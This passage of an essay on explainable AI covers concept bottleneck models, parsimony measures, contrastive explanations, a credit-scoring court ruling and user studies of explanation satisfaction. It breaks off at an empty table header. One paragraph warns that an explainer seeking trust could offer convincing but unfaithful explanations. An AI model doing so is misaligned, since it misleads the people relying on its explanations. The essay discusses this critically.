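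The researchers also scattered patches from a class's four top concepts at random over a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still labelled more than 80% of these pictures correctly. A list of parts describes the network's behaviour on those classes well, since the arrangement of the parts hardly matters, but it leaves out information when the network depends on where the parts are.

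### Models that must use the concepts

TCAV and ACE are used to look for concepts in a network after training, whereas Koh and colleagues design the network so that it must use them. Their concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts from the picture, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Developers take an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and add a penalty during training whenever a unit's output differs from the human annotation for its concept.

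This restriction does not always reduce accuracy much. Koh and colleagues trained models to grade knee X-rays on a four-level scale using ten clinical concepts. Their best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. The knee task is a favourable case, because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model, which used 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, misidentified 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

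A reader can test a bottleneck model's explanation by changing the value of a concept. If a radiologist lowers the value of "joint space too narrow" and the predicted grade falls, she has learned that this concept affected the prediction. If she notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct the value and the model will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues stress that such changes affect only the model's estimate, so they don't show what would happen to a real knee.

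In their experiments, linear classifiers used to read the bird concepts from an ordinary network had an error of 9.3%, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. A method that looks for concepts after training may therefore not find the one the reader wants to ask about, because an ordinary network may not have learned it.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) identifies three remaining problems. One is the work of annotating every training picture with concepts. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a way to reduce this work by using a small annotated set to convert a layer of an existing network into a bottleneck. Other methods have a language model propose the concepts and a model trained on pictures and text detect them, but the labels are then only as reliable as the second model.

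Another problem is leakage. Many bottleneck models pass on graded values, such as a probability of 0.6 for "grey coat", and training can encode extra information in the exact value. Suppose a wolf classifier gives "grey coat" 0.62 when there is snow and 0.58 when there is none. The final step can use that difference to detect snow, while a reader sees only "grey coat". Restricting concepts to yes or no prevents this, but Park notes that it often reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 39.3% to 38.0%.

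The last problem is that standard bottleneck models treat concepts as unrelated. Birds with a black crown usually have a black throat too, but correcting the first concept leaves the model's estimate of the second unchanged. To solve this, Park assumes that each picture belongs to one of several hidden groups, each with its own typical combination of concepts. In a collection of portraits, one group might be people who have dressed up. If a user tells the model that a person is wearing earrings, the model raises its estimates that the person belongs to that group and is wearing a necklace.

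Park's model identified 72.4% of birds correctly with yes/no concepts, while a standard bottleneck with graded values identified 67.5%. Preventing leakage therefore does not have to reduce accuracy.

### Parsimony and how to compute it

The argument for keeping a list of concepts short is separate, and it rests on parsimony, the use of few and simple parts. *Unifying VXAI* argues that people struggle with too much information, so a concise explanation is easier to take in. The review treats parsimony as a proxy for understandability that can be computed.

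Nauta and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, divide the idea into compactness, which is the size of the explanation, and covariate complexity, which is how hard its features and their interactions are to understand. Carter and colleagues' sets of 50 pixels are compact enough, but their covariate complexity is too high. The list of 300 named concepts uses features that are easy enough to understand but is too long.

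Researchers have proposed several ways to compute these properties:

| Measure | What software computes | Simpler when |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Features above a threshold, rules in a set, or words in a text | Lower |
| Entropy | How evenly importance is spread over the features | Lower |
| Cohesion | Area of the smallest box around the important region, or differences between neighbouring scores | Lower |
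| Overlap | How many cases fall under more than one rule | Lower |
| Input mutual information | How much detail of the input the explanation retains | Lower |
| Covariate homogeneity | How consistently a feature matches one concept that people have labelled | Higher |

Size is by far the most common basis for the parsimony measures in *Unifying VXAI*, which lists 51 works that propose a size measure. Entropy is another measure of parsimony, and it needs no threshold. It is 0.72 bits if snow has 80% of the importance and ear shape has 20%, and 15.6 bits if the importance is spread evenly over all 50,176 pixels of a heatmap.

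To measure covariate homogeneity, software might compare the region a feature highlights with the outline of a labelled part, such as a beak, by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. A feature that highlights the beak in many pictures gets a high score.

These numbers leave out much of what makes an explanation readable. "Mostly unit 31, a little unit 207" has the same number of parts and the same entropy as the line about snow, but the owner learns nothing from it. Covariate homogeneity could detect the difference only by checking the features against annotators' labels, and it cannot show whether this reader knows the word or draws the right conclusion from it.

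An explanation's measured size may not match how large it seems to a person. For this reason, *FunnyBirds* (2023), a collection of artificial bird pictures for testing explanation methods, leaves compactness out of its automatic tests and argues that comparing compactness across different types of explanation requires people. For example, a heatmap with one bright patch over the snow contains 50,176 scores, but a viewer may see it as a single thing.

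An uninformative explanation can also score well on parsimony. *Unifying VXAI* gives the example of a method that names the same concept for every input, so its output is as short as possible but almost certainly wrong. The review therefore ranks faithfulness above parsimony, and says that automatic scores cannot replace human judgements of whether an explanation is accessible or helpful. Experiments with readers are also needed to find out how short an explanation needs to be, because the scores don't measure this.

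### Three settings for understandability

Making an explanation simpler can make it less faithful. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lets the user choose how to balance simplicity and faithfulness. It explains an image network with two functions. One estimates concepts from the network's internal features, and the other combines those concepts to reproduce the network's output.

Users can choose the form of the explanation's functions. A weighted sum, for example, is easier to follow than an arbitrary formula. They can also limit the number of concepts, typically to 16 or 32, and decide whether concepts take yes/no values, probabilities or unrestricted numbers. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that people reason more easily with "a bed is present" than with "the probability of a bed is 0.74".

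They tested the effect of the values on networks that recognise scenes, using weighted sums and a fixed number of concepts for each network. They measured the average gap between the explanation's output and the network's, so a smaller number means a closer match:

| Network's task | Unrestricted numbers | Yes/no values |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 0.93 | 4.20 |
| 16 groups of scenes | 1.26 | 2.95 |
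| Individual scene types | 2.20 | 4.12 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that more understandable explanations are less faithful to the network, but their evidence is mixed. They rank probabilities as harder to understand than yes/no values, yet on the indoor/outdoor task probabilities matched the network less well, with a gap of 6.79. The yes/no explanations also used concepts from human annotations of the pictures, while the probability explanations used concepts estimated from the network's features. Some of the difference may therefore reflect a mismatch between what annotators saw and what the network detected. The researchers did not test the explanations on readers, so their ranking of understandability is an assumption.

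The settings also changed which concepts appeared. For one network's label "bedroom", the top three yes/no concepts were bed, building and pillow, with building counting against the label. When the explanation had to reproduce only the network's chosen label, not its full output, the top three were cap, buffet and saucepan. With unrestricted numbers and the full output, they were wardrobe, pitcher and flag. Across all the settings, two top-ten lists for the same label typically shared only one or two concepts.

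This is a serious problem for anyone who shows a reader a single short list. Each list is easy to read, and a reader who saw only "bed" and "pillow" would have no reason to suspect that a different setting would have produced a different list. A close match with the model's output doesn't show which list is right, because, as Nauta and colleagues point out, an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs without following the same reasoning.

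### What a short list can leave out

The main objection to concept explanations is that the list of concepts may omit what mattered to the decision. Kim and colleagues accept that no translation into human concepts will cover everything. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raises a related concern that bottleneck models may discard information in the picture that the experts' concepts do not capture. Such a list could easily miss cues like hairstyle, in the network that sorted doctors from nurses, or fine variations in brightness, in the fake-face detector.

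Supporters of concepts can reply that a few of them often account for most of a model's behaviour. Ghorbani and colleagues rebuilt pictures by adding concepts in order of importance, and the first five were enough to recover about 80% of the network's original accuracy. When they removed those five instead, the network misclassified more than 80% of the pictures it had previously got right. ACE found the concepts without being given a list, so the reply also covers visible but unexpected cues, such as hairstyle.

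The reply is weaker for rare cues. ACE is designed to discard patches that appear in too few pictures to form a cluster, such as grass that shows up behind only one police van. This keeps the concepts coherent, but the owner of a faulty classifier may be looking for one of these rare cues. ACE also works with patches, so it is poorly suited to finding a faint pattern that covers the whole picture.

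Explanations from bottleneck models can be defended differently, because these models predict the label from the concepts alone. If leakage is under control, a full list of the concepts and their values therefore covers everything in the picture that affected the label. But the bird model has 112 concepts, and a list shortened for the reader is open to the same objection as before, that it may leave out something that affected the label.

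A more modest reply is to report what the listed concepts don't explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe an earlier method, ELUDE, which splits a prediction into the part that the available concepts can account for and the part they cannot. An owner who reads "mostly snow, a little ear shape, and a third unexplained" knows that something is missing and can look for it in a heatmap.

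## The case for answering the question the reader asked

An owner who reads "mostly snow, a little ear shape, and a third unexplained" may not need to know about the unexplained third, depending on what they asked. If they asked why the classifier chose "wolf" over "husky", the unexplained third matters only if it favoured one of those labels. Some researchers therefore hold that an explanation is intelligible when it fits the reader's question, and that whether it uses pixels or concepts is less important.

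The best-known defence of this view is Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of the social sciences that draws on more than 250 publications about how people explain things to each other. Miller complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the people who know a model best are poor judges of what will help a lay user. He concluded that explanations are contrastive, selected and social, and that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities.

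### Facts and foils

A person who asks "Why P?" usually means "Why P rather than Q?", which makes the question contrastive. The philosopher Peter Lipton called P, what happened, the fact, and Q, what the person expected instead, the foil. Speakers often leave the foil out, as in Miller's example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but it doesn't help someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason for doing either.

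*Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which formally models questions about why one thing happened rather than another, cites Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981). Garfinkel discusses the bank robber Willie Sutton, who told a priest that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than earning an honest living. Sutton's answer was clear, but it didn't tell the priest what he wanted to know, because it explained why Sutton robbed banks rather than something else.

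A foil also makes the explainer's job easier. The philosopher David Lewis held that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, but that history has no natural end, so the explainer needs a way to choose which causes to mention. With a foil, the explainer can look for what differs between the event and the foil. *Explainable AI* (2017) reports Lipton's argument that one can therefore answer a contrastive question completely without knowing every cause of the event.

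Miller gives the example of an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. In its simple model, spiders have eight legs, eight eyes and no wings, while beetles have six legs, two eyes and two wings. "It has eight legs" is enough to explain why the program answered "spider" instead of "beetle". A full explanation of "spider" would have to list every feature.

Lipton added that the fact and the foil need largely similar histories, or the differences will not stand out. "Why wolf rather than husky?" meets this condition, but "Why wolf rather than teapot?" does not, because almost everything in the picture counts against "teapot".

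Miller goes as far as to say that people request only contrastive explanations. Two of the philosophers he cites, Van Bouwel and Weber, disagree. They distinguish four kinds of question, which the husky's owner might put like this:

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why did the classifier label this dog "wolf"? |
| Contrast between properties | Why did it label this dog "wolf" rather than "husky"? |
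| Contrast between objects | Why did it label this dog "wolf" but the neighbour's dog "husky"? |
| Contrast over time | Why did it label this dog "wolf" in January but "husky" in July? |

Van Bouwel and Weber argue that people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, and plain-fact questions when they are curious about how something fits into the world. The answer to a plain-fact question must be an unbroken causal chain. If they are right, a short contrastive answer would be too little for some readers, perhaps including the engineer who built the classifier.

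### The husky as a contrast and as a counterfactual

Suppose that the classifier adds up points for each label, and that the photograph of the husky in the snow produces these totals:

| Source of points | "Wolf" | "Husky" |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 4 | 0 |
| Grey coat | 3 | 3 |
| Ear shape | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed starting value | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 6 |

Like a contrastive heatmap, a contrastive explanation leaves out the coat: "It chose wolf over husky because of the snow and, to a lesser extent, the ears."

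A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. If the background were grass instead of snow, "wolf" would lose 4 points and "husky" would win by 6 to 4. The counterfactual explanation for the owner is therefore "With grass behind it, the answer would have been husky." The ears belong in the contrastive answer, but changing them alone would still leave "wolf" ahead by 7 to 6.

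Miller warns against confusing the foil with the counterfactual used in reasoning about causes. In this example, the foil is a different outcome, the label "husky", while the counterfactual is a case in which a cause, the snow, is absent.

Some evidence suggests that people reason this way without prompting. Miller describes an experiment in which participants watched two balls collide and judged what would have happened without the collision. Eye tracking showed their gaze following the path the ball would have taken.

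The owner can check a counterfactual by editing the photograph and running the classifier again, but the counterfactual covers only that change. Ribeiro and colleagues' original classifier also responded to light backgrounds, so an owner who had heard only about grass might wrongly expect the label "husky" for a photograph taken on a pale beach.

Neither kind of answer settles the dispute over which units an explanation should use. "Snow" and "grass" are concepts, and someone must first show that the model responds to them. Elisha and colleagues tested contrastive heatmaps, which answer the same question in pixels. Knowing the reader's question helps an explainer decide what to leave out, but not how large the remaining units should be.

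### Selection and conversation

Miller's second finding is that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. The causes of any physical event go back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops. They select one or two causes, and biases affect which ones they select.

Miller distinguishes explanation from causal attribution, which means identifying causes. Showing a person a chain of causes is attribution, and he doubts that a lay user could interpret the chain, however well a designer presented it. By this standard, people who view a heatmap still have to build their own explanation from it.

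Selection can also leave out an unexpected cue, as supporters of heatmaps object. The foil partly answers this objection because it justifies leaving out the husky's coat, which favoured neither label, but it doesn't justify leaving out the ears. An explainer who mentions only the snow must also judge which differences are large enough to matter.

Miller says that statistical generalisations do not satisfy people unless a cause accompanies them, but this claim needs a qualification for trained models. When a user asks the arthropod program how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it answers that almost all eight-legged animals in its training set were labelled "spider". This statistic explains something because training on those pictures produced the rule. The owner of the snow classifier would learn just as much from hearing that every wolf in the training pictures had snow behind it.

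Miller calls explanation "social", meaning that it transfers knowledge from one party to another and depends on what the explainer thinks the other already believes. After his arthropod program cites the eight legs, the user asks why it counted eight and not six, and the program highlights the legs on the picture. A designer can therefore use words to answer one question and a picture to answer the next.

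An explanation can suit its reader and still be unfaithful. Miller notes that the explainer and the reader may have different goals. If a system is meant to win trust, a convincing explanation might serve that goal better than one that is likely to be true. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausible but unfaithful explanations is especially relevant here, because an explainer who knows what readers expect can more easily mislead them.

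### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a person can demand when a company explains an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified only as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

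The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK this information. The company argued in court that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret, but lost in 2019. It had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her, and the information it sent her even indicated that her credit was very good. The company disclosed nothing more after the ruling, and Vienna's city authorities refused to enforce it, so CK went to court again.

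The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a list of what the company owed her:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires. The Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves national courts to decide the dispute.

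The judges began with the word "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR stress that the information must be useful, the Romanian that it must be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it must be important. The English and German words can refer to both intelligibility and value. The judges treated all these meanings as complementary. They then concluded that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it.

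The Court held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company cannot satisfy this right by giving her only "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step in detail, because neither would be "sufficiently concise and intelligible". The husky owner's table of 50,176 scores would be inadequate for the same reason.

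The explanation must let the person understand which of their personal data the company used, however complex the system is. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release with no binding force, adds that the person must understand how the company used the data. The judgment's reference to procedure and principles supports this. If the company's actual assessment differed from the favourable result it reported to CK, the company must explain the difference.

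The Court also said the Vienna court "could" find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, in which the company would tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court offered this as one acceptable answer for profiling of this kind, but did not require it.

### Who gets to see the formula?

In *Explaining Credit Scores*, Langenbucher and Bauer doubt that the ruling helps consumers. An ordinary reader may not be able to follow a formula. Specialists can condense it into something that an ordinary reader, or at least another expert, can follow, but only if they have access to it. And if only the company can compute counterfactuals, it can choose the ones that make its decisions look best.

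Suppose CK would have passed if she had either had one fewer credit card or been a man. A company could report only the credit card. The explanation would be true and CK would understand it, but she would never learn that she had a much better reason to contest the decision.

Langenbucher and Bauer overstate the problem when they say the ruling makes expert simplifications impossible. The Court held that a formula alone is not enough, but a company can still supply one with a readable explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. The Vienna court appointed an expert, which suggests that the authority or court can have one examine the formula.

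But this route is slow and depends on someone bringing a case. CK was still in court more than five years after the 2019 ruling in her favour. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), consumers still have no direct right to the scoring logic.

The objection is therefore weak as a complaint about intelligibility but strong as a complaint about faithfulness. CK needs a short answer, but someone else needs enough detail to check whether it is true and fairly chosen. Langenbucher and Bauer propose a neutral body, probably a public one, with access to the model, to write standardised explanations for consumers. This would stop the company from choosing its own examples, and CK would not have to read the formula.

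### Physicians and patients

Medical predictions often reach several readers who have different decisions to make. *Explainable AI in healthcare* notes that the relevant information may vary greatly between them. In interviews that Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, clinicians cared more about how to act on an output than about a system's technical details.

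*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a clinical scenario to compare physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, which give the causes of a result or the process behind it. The patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations. One possible reason is that physicians want to check a diagnosis, while patients want to know what could have made it different.

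A counterfactual explanation can be useless to a patient. *Beyond the Black Box*, a review of AI in neurosurgery, gives the example of a model that predicts a poor surgical outcome but would have predicted a good one if the patient were ten years younger. A surgeon learns from this that age weighed heavily in the prediction, but the patient cannot act on it.

Patients don't always want the shorter explanation either. In a bachelor's thesis, *Assessing Doctor and Patient explanation and information needs of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Kazokas (2024) used a scenario about a low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour. The patient group preferred long, descriptive explanations of the mechanism, while the doctors preferred brief causal ones and were less satisfied overall.

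These preferences may depend as much on presentation as on the question an explanation answers. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) tested members of the public and medical students with two attribution methods, SHAP, which uses Shapley values, and a form of occlusion. Participants said they understood the occlusion explanations better and trusted them more. But once the researchers took format into account, the only remaining difference was between occlusion explanations in text and SHAP explanations in charts. The participants seem largely to have preferred text. A study that compares counterfactual explanations with other kinds has to keep the format constant, or it may also measure a preference for text.

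Satisfaction is also weak evidence that an explanation helped. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. When the AI was right, the explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13%. But a persuasive explanation made them more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right.

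Physicians responded differently. According to DHInsights, a digital health publication, the explanations did not make them significantly more accurate than seeing the AI's prediction alone, but their confidence better reflected whether they were right. Physicians could compare the explanation with what they already knew about skin disease, which most laypeople could not do however easy the text was to read.

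### Can an explanation that depends on the reader still fail?

One explanation can serve many people if they have the same question and understand the words. "With grass behind it, the answer would have been husky" would work for the dog's owner, a neighbour and probably a child, but it would not help an engineer who wants to know which training pictures to replace.

Miller advises matching an answer to the level of the question, and the husky example can be explained at several levels. The classifier labeled the husky a wolf because of the snow, it relied on snow because of its training pictures, and Ribeiro and colleagues chose those pictures to produce a bad classifier. A system that can hold a conversation could give whichever of these answers a person asks for, but a company that sends everyone the same letter has to guess which one each reader wants.

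Even if intelligibility depends on the reader, an explanation can plainly fail once the reader and the question are fixed. An Austrian court found that the phrase "equal weighting", though simple, did not enable CK to understand how the company had arrived at her score. The philosopher Henk de Regt likewise treats understanding as relative to a person's skills but not as a matter of opinion.

The view is harder to defend when the reader's question rests on a mistake. Suppose the owner asks, "Which part of the dog made it look like a wolf?" The ears did add a point, so "the ears" is a true answer to the question asked and may satisfy the owner, but it leaves out the snow. The unwarned participants in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment were in a similar position.

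Miller's arthropod program handles such a question better. When the user asks why it did not label an eight-legged animal an octopus, it corrects the user's assumption by replying that it can only classify arthropods. The husky's owner likewise needs to be told that the ears mattered a little, but the snow behind the dog mattered four times as much.

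## Is understanding what readers report or what they can do?

Suppose a classifier labels a husky a wolf, and the owner asks which part of the dog looked like a wolf. If the answer is "the ears", the owner may well say that the explanation was clear. But the owner would probably expect "wolf" again for the same husky on a lawn, and the classifier would answer "husky". Some researchers treat clarity as an experience that only the reader can report, while others treat understanding as an ability, which a reader can claim without having.

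### Asking the reader

The case for asking readers is that nobody else can tell whether an explanation made sense to them, and people who find one confusing may stop reading. Many explanations also feel good to receive or produce. Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), in *Motivated to learn*, call this feeling explanatory satisfaction and suggest it might motivate people to keep inquiring.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system or process. Their Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight statements, which people rate from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement) after working with a system. In shortened form, they include:

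- I understand this explanation of how the tool works.
- This explanation has sufficient detail.
- This explanation seems complete.
- This explanation lets me judge when I should trust the tool.

Hoffman and colleagues checked the statements by asking 35 people at a research meeting how essential each one was. They dropped a ninth statement, about irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing. Answers to the scale were consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 (1 is the maximum). Eight students and junior researchers then used the scale to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations scored higher, but the difference was marginally significant.

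Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale is valid. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as widely used but not psychometrically validated. The test with eight people was also easy, because the bad explanations were sparse and contained some false statements that a person who has driven a car might notice. The owner of an image classifier usually cannot tell when an explanation of it is false.

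Researchers still rely on such ratings. The user study in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave all its participants an adapted version of the eight statements. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some visual explanations came with text written by a language model. The text moderately raised people's ratings of their own understanding, and their ratings of trust rose too. These results are good evidence that people found the pictures easier to take in with text, but not that they knew more about the model.

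### De Regt's criterion

Henk de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) explains understanding without relying on the feeling of it. He calls a scientific theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. For example, a physicist who uses the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules can tell what will happen when she heats a sealed container of gas. The molecules will move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise. She needs an equation only to work out by how much.

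The criterion depends on the scientists as well as the theory, because people with different training can draw different consequences from the same ideas. But whether the physicist can tell what the gas will do is still a matter of fact.

De Regt wrote about communities of physicists, so applying his criterion to one person reading about one classifier extends it beyond what he wrote about. Under the extended criterion, an explanation would be intelligible to a reader who can use it to tell, at least roughly, what the model will do in new cases. "It looked at the snow" meets this criterion for most readers, but the table of 50,176 scores doesn't, even for a reader who adds them up.

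A historical case suggests that part of de Regt's account is too strong. In the version he developed with Dennis Dieks, scientists gain understanding from a theory when it has qualities that suit their skills, such as being easy to visualise or identifying causes. Christiaan Huygens did not accept attraction between distant bodies as a proper explanation of gravity, but he could follow Newton's theory, both in outline and in its mathematics. So people can apparently understand a theory that lacks the qualities they look for in an explanation.

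This objection does little to weaken the idea that understanding is an ability, because Huygens had the ability. It is a bigger problem for satisfaction scales. Huygens might well have disagreed that Newton's explanation was "satisfying", and a researcher who relied on his rating would have underestimated how much he understood. Similarly, the owner who thinks snow is a ridiculous reason to call a dog a wolf understands the explanation but might rate it poorly.

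In *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, a review of de Regt's book, Lawler raises a different problem. De Regt presents the criterion only as sufficient, so a theory that fails it may still be intelligible, and the criterion can't serve as a test. Lawler also argues that recognising consequences is a manifestation of intelligibility, not a condition for it. If so, a reader's correct predictions are evidence of understanding, but wrong predictions don't prove that the reader understood nothing.

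### The prediction test

Researchers in explainable AI call a model simulatable if a person can work out its output from its input. In the strict sense, the person must be able to go through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time. An owner could do that for the imaginary classifier that adds up a few points for snow, coat and ears, but nobody could for a network with millions of internal numbers.

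The prediction test, also called forward simulation, is less demanding. Participants first see a series of inputs, each with the model's output and an explanation. They then see new inputs and explanations and predict the model's outputs, which are hidden so that participants can't copy them. The researcher compares their accuracy with that of guessing.

The comparison with guessing can mislead when people know the subject. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of animals correctly. A participant who ignores the explanations and names each animal correctly will predict 90% of its answers. Baer and colleagues point out that earlier studies of how faithfulness affects people, including Colin and colleagues' prediction experiments with heatmaps, all used images or other tasks in which intuition can make up for a poor explanation.

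Dodge and Burnett (2020), in *Position*, describe further difficulties from their own work. In one experiment, people predicted an AI system's next action at 14 decision points, choosing from four options each time. Some decisions were so easy that nearly everyone was right, even without an explanation, and others were so hard that nearly everyone was wrong. The researchers could not use either kind to tell which explanation was better. Participants' interest in the task and experience with the subject also affected their scores. Some wrong answers were closer than others, but it was hard to give partial credit for them.

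Any such test can cover only the cases that fit in the time available. Those 14 decisions filled a two-hour session, while the system had trained on 30,000 episodes. A good score shows that people can predict what the system does in the cases the researcher picked, which may be a small part of its behavior.

### Two hundred people and a simulated AI

Baer and colleagues designed an experiment in which intuition would not help. They showed randomly wandering curves to 200 people recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers had added either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) to each curve, and this feature took up 15% of the curve's length. Participants believed that an AI was sorting the curves, but there was no model. The researchers had fixed each answer in advance, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would be.

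The explanation was a heatmap laid over the curve. Participants needed it to find the inserted peak or valley, because the random part of each curve had peaks and valleys of about the same size. They still had to work out that an inserted peak meant A and an inserted valley meant B.

Each participant saw heatmaps of one quality. In the best condition, the highlighted region matched the inserted feature. In the others, the researchers shifted the region sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the feature and the rest covered the adjacent curve. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without it. They also described the pattern they thought the AI used, and two coders checked the descriptions against the true rule.

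| Heatmap correctness | People | Mean accuracy (chance = .5) | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower with the 70% and 55% heatmaps than with fully correct ones. It was not detectably lower with the 55% heatmaps than with the 70% ones, and the data ruled out a further loss of .10, or two more errors in 20. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the results fit anything from no loss to a loss of about .15. Baer and colleagues suggest that heatmaps stop being useful for prediction below some threshold between 70% and 100%.

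Of the 51 people who saw the fully correct heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many of the others did little better than guessing, a split that the mean doesn't show. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. So the less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

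The results for the correct heatmaps may be the most discouraging for designers of explanations. The heatmaps were as faithful as a heatmap can be and the rule was simple, but only 14 of the 51 people named it. Across all four conditions, 23 people described only the highlighted areas and not the curve underneath, which suggests that they never worked out what the colours were for.

The experiment had no group that saw curves without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the poor heatmaps were merely useless or drew people's attention away from the right place. The simulated AI never made a mistake and used one rule on one kind of data. A real classifier is likely to be harder to predict.

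### Did people know how well they had done?

After the test, participants rated five statements adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' scale. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the 70% and 55% heatmaps, 40% and 37% agreed, although average accuracy in those groups was close to chance.

Baer and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher ratings predicted better. With fully correct heatmaps, the correlations between ratings and accuracy were weak to moderate, from .28 to .43. With all the other heatmaps, they were mostly near zero, so a person's rating was little or no help in estimating their accuracy.

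The near-zero correlations in the two worst groups are only weak evidence against self-ratings. If everyone in a group had tossed a coin for each of the 20 predictions, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about .11. The actual figures were .131 and .125, so most of the variation in these groups was probably luck, which no rating could have tracked. The 85% group provides stronger evidence against self-ratings. Its scores varied more (.179) and some of its members predicted well, yet most of the correlations were still close to zero.

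Even among people who saw correct heatmaps, the link between ratings and accuracy came mostly from those who predicted well. Among the 28 who scored below .8, ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy. Developers most need to identify these readers, but could not have done so from their questionnaires. But this analysis was exploratory, and splitting a small group by its scores tends to weaken any correlation within each half.

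### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists found a similar gap long before anyone studied heatmaps. Most people would say they understand how a refrigerator works but would struggle to explain it step by step. Waytz (2017) uses this example in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* to introduce a finding that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named in 2002. In experiments, people feel they know how bicycles or zips work until someone asks for a detailed explanation, and then their confidence falls sharply.

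*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which users saw explanations of an AI model's behaviour. The users felt that they understood the model, but they did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) draws on Keil's experiments to argue that people's sense of understanding is often disconnected from their actual understanding, and that this may affect scientists' judgements too.

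Hoffman and colleagues, who knew about this research, recommend asking people to explain what they understand, which can correct an overestimate. A researcher could therefore ask the husky's owner to explain how the classifier works before asking whether the explanation was clear. But the owner may then give a more cautious rating without being better informed. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining something unrelated also exposes the illusion. If explaining a zip makes people less sure that they understand a refrigerator, their doubt can't come from finding a gap in what they know about refrigerators.

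### Fluent explanations and confidence

Language models make this problem more urgent because they can write a polished explanation of almost anything. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that studies of such explanations still tend to measure trust and reliance, and few measure whether people make better decisions.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured both confidence and accuracy. In their first study, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. They answered once alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either text from a language model or a heatmap.

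| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
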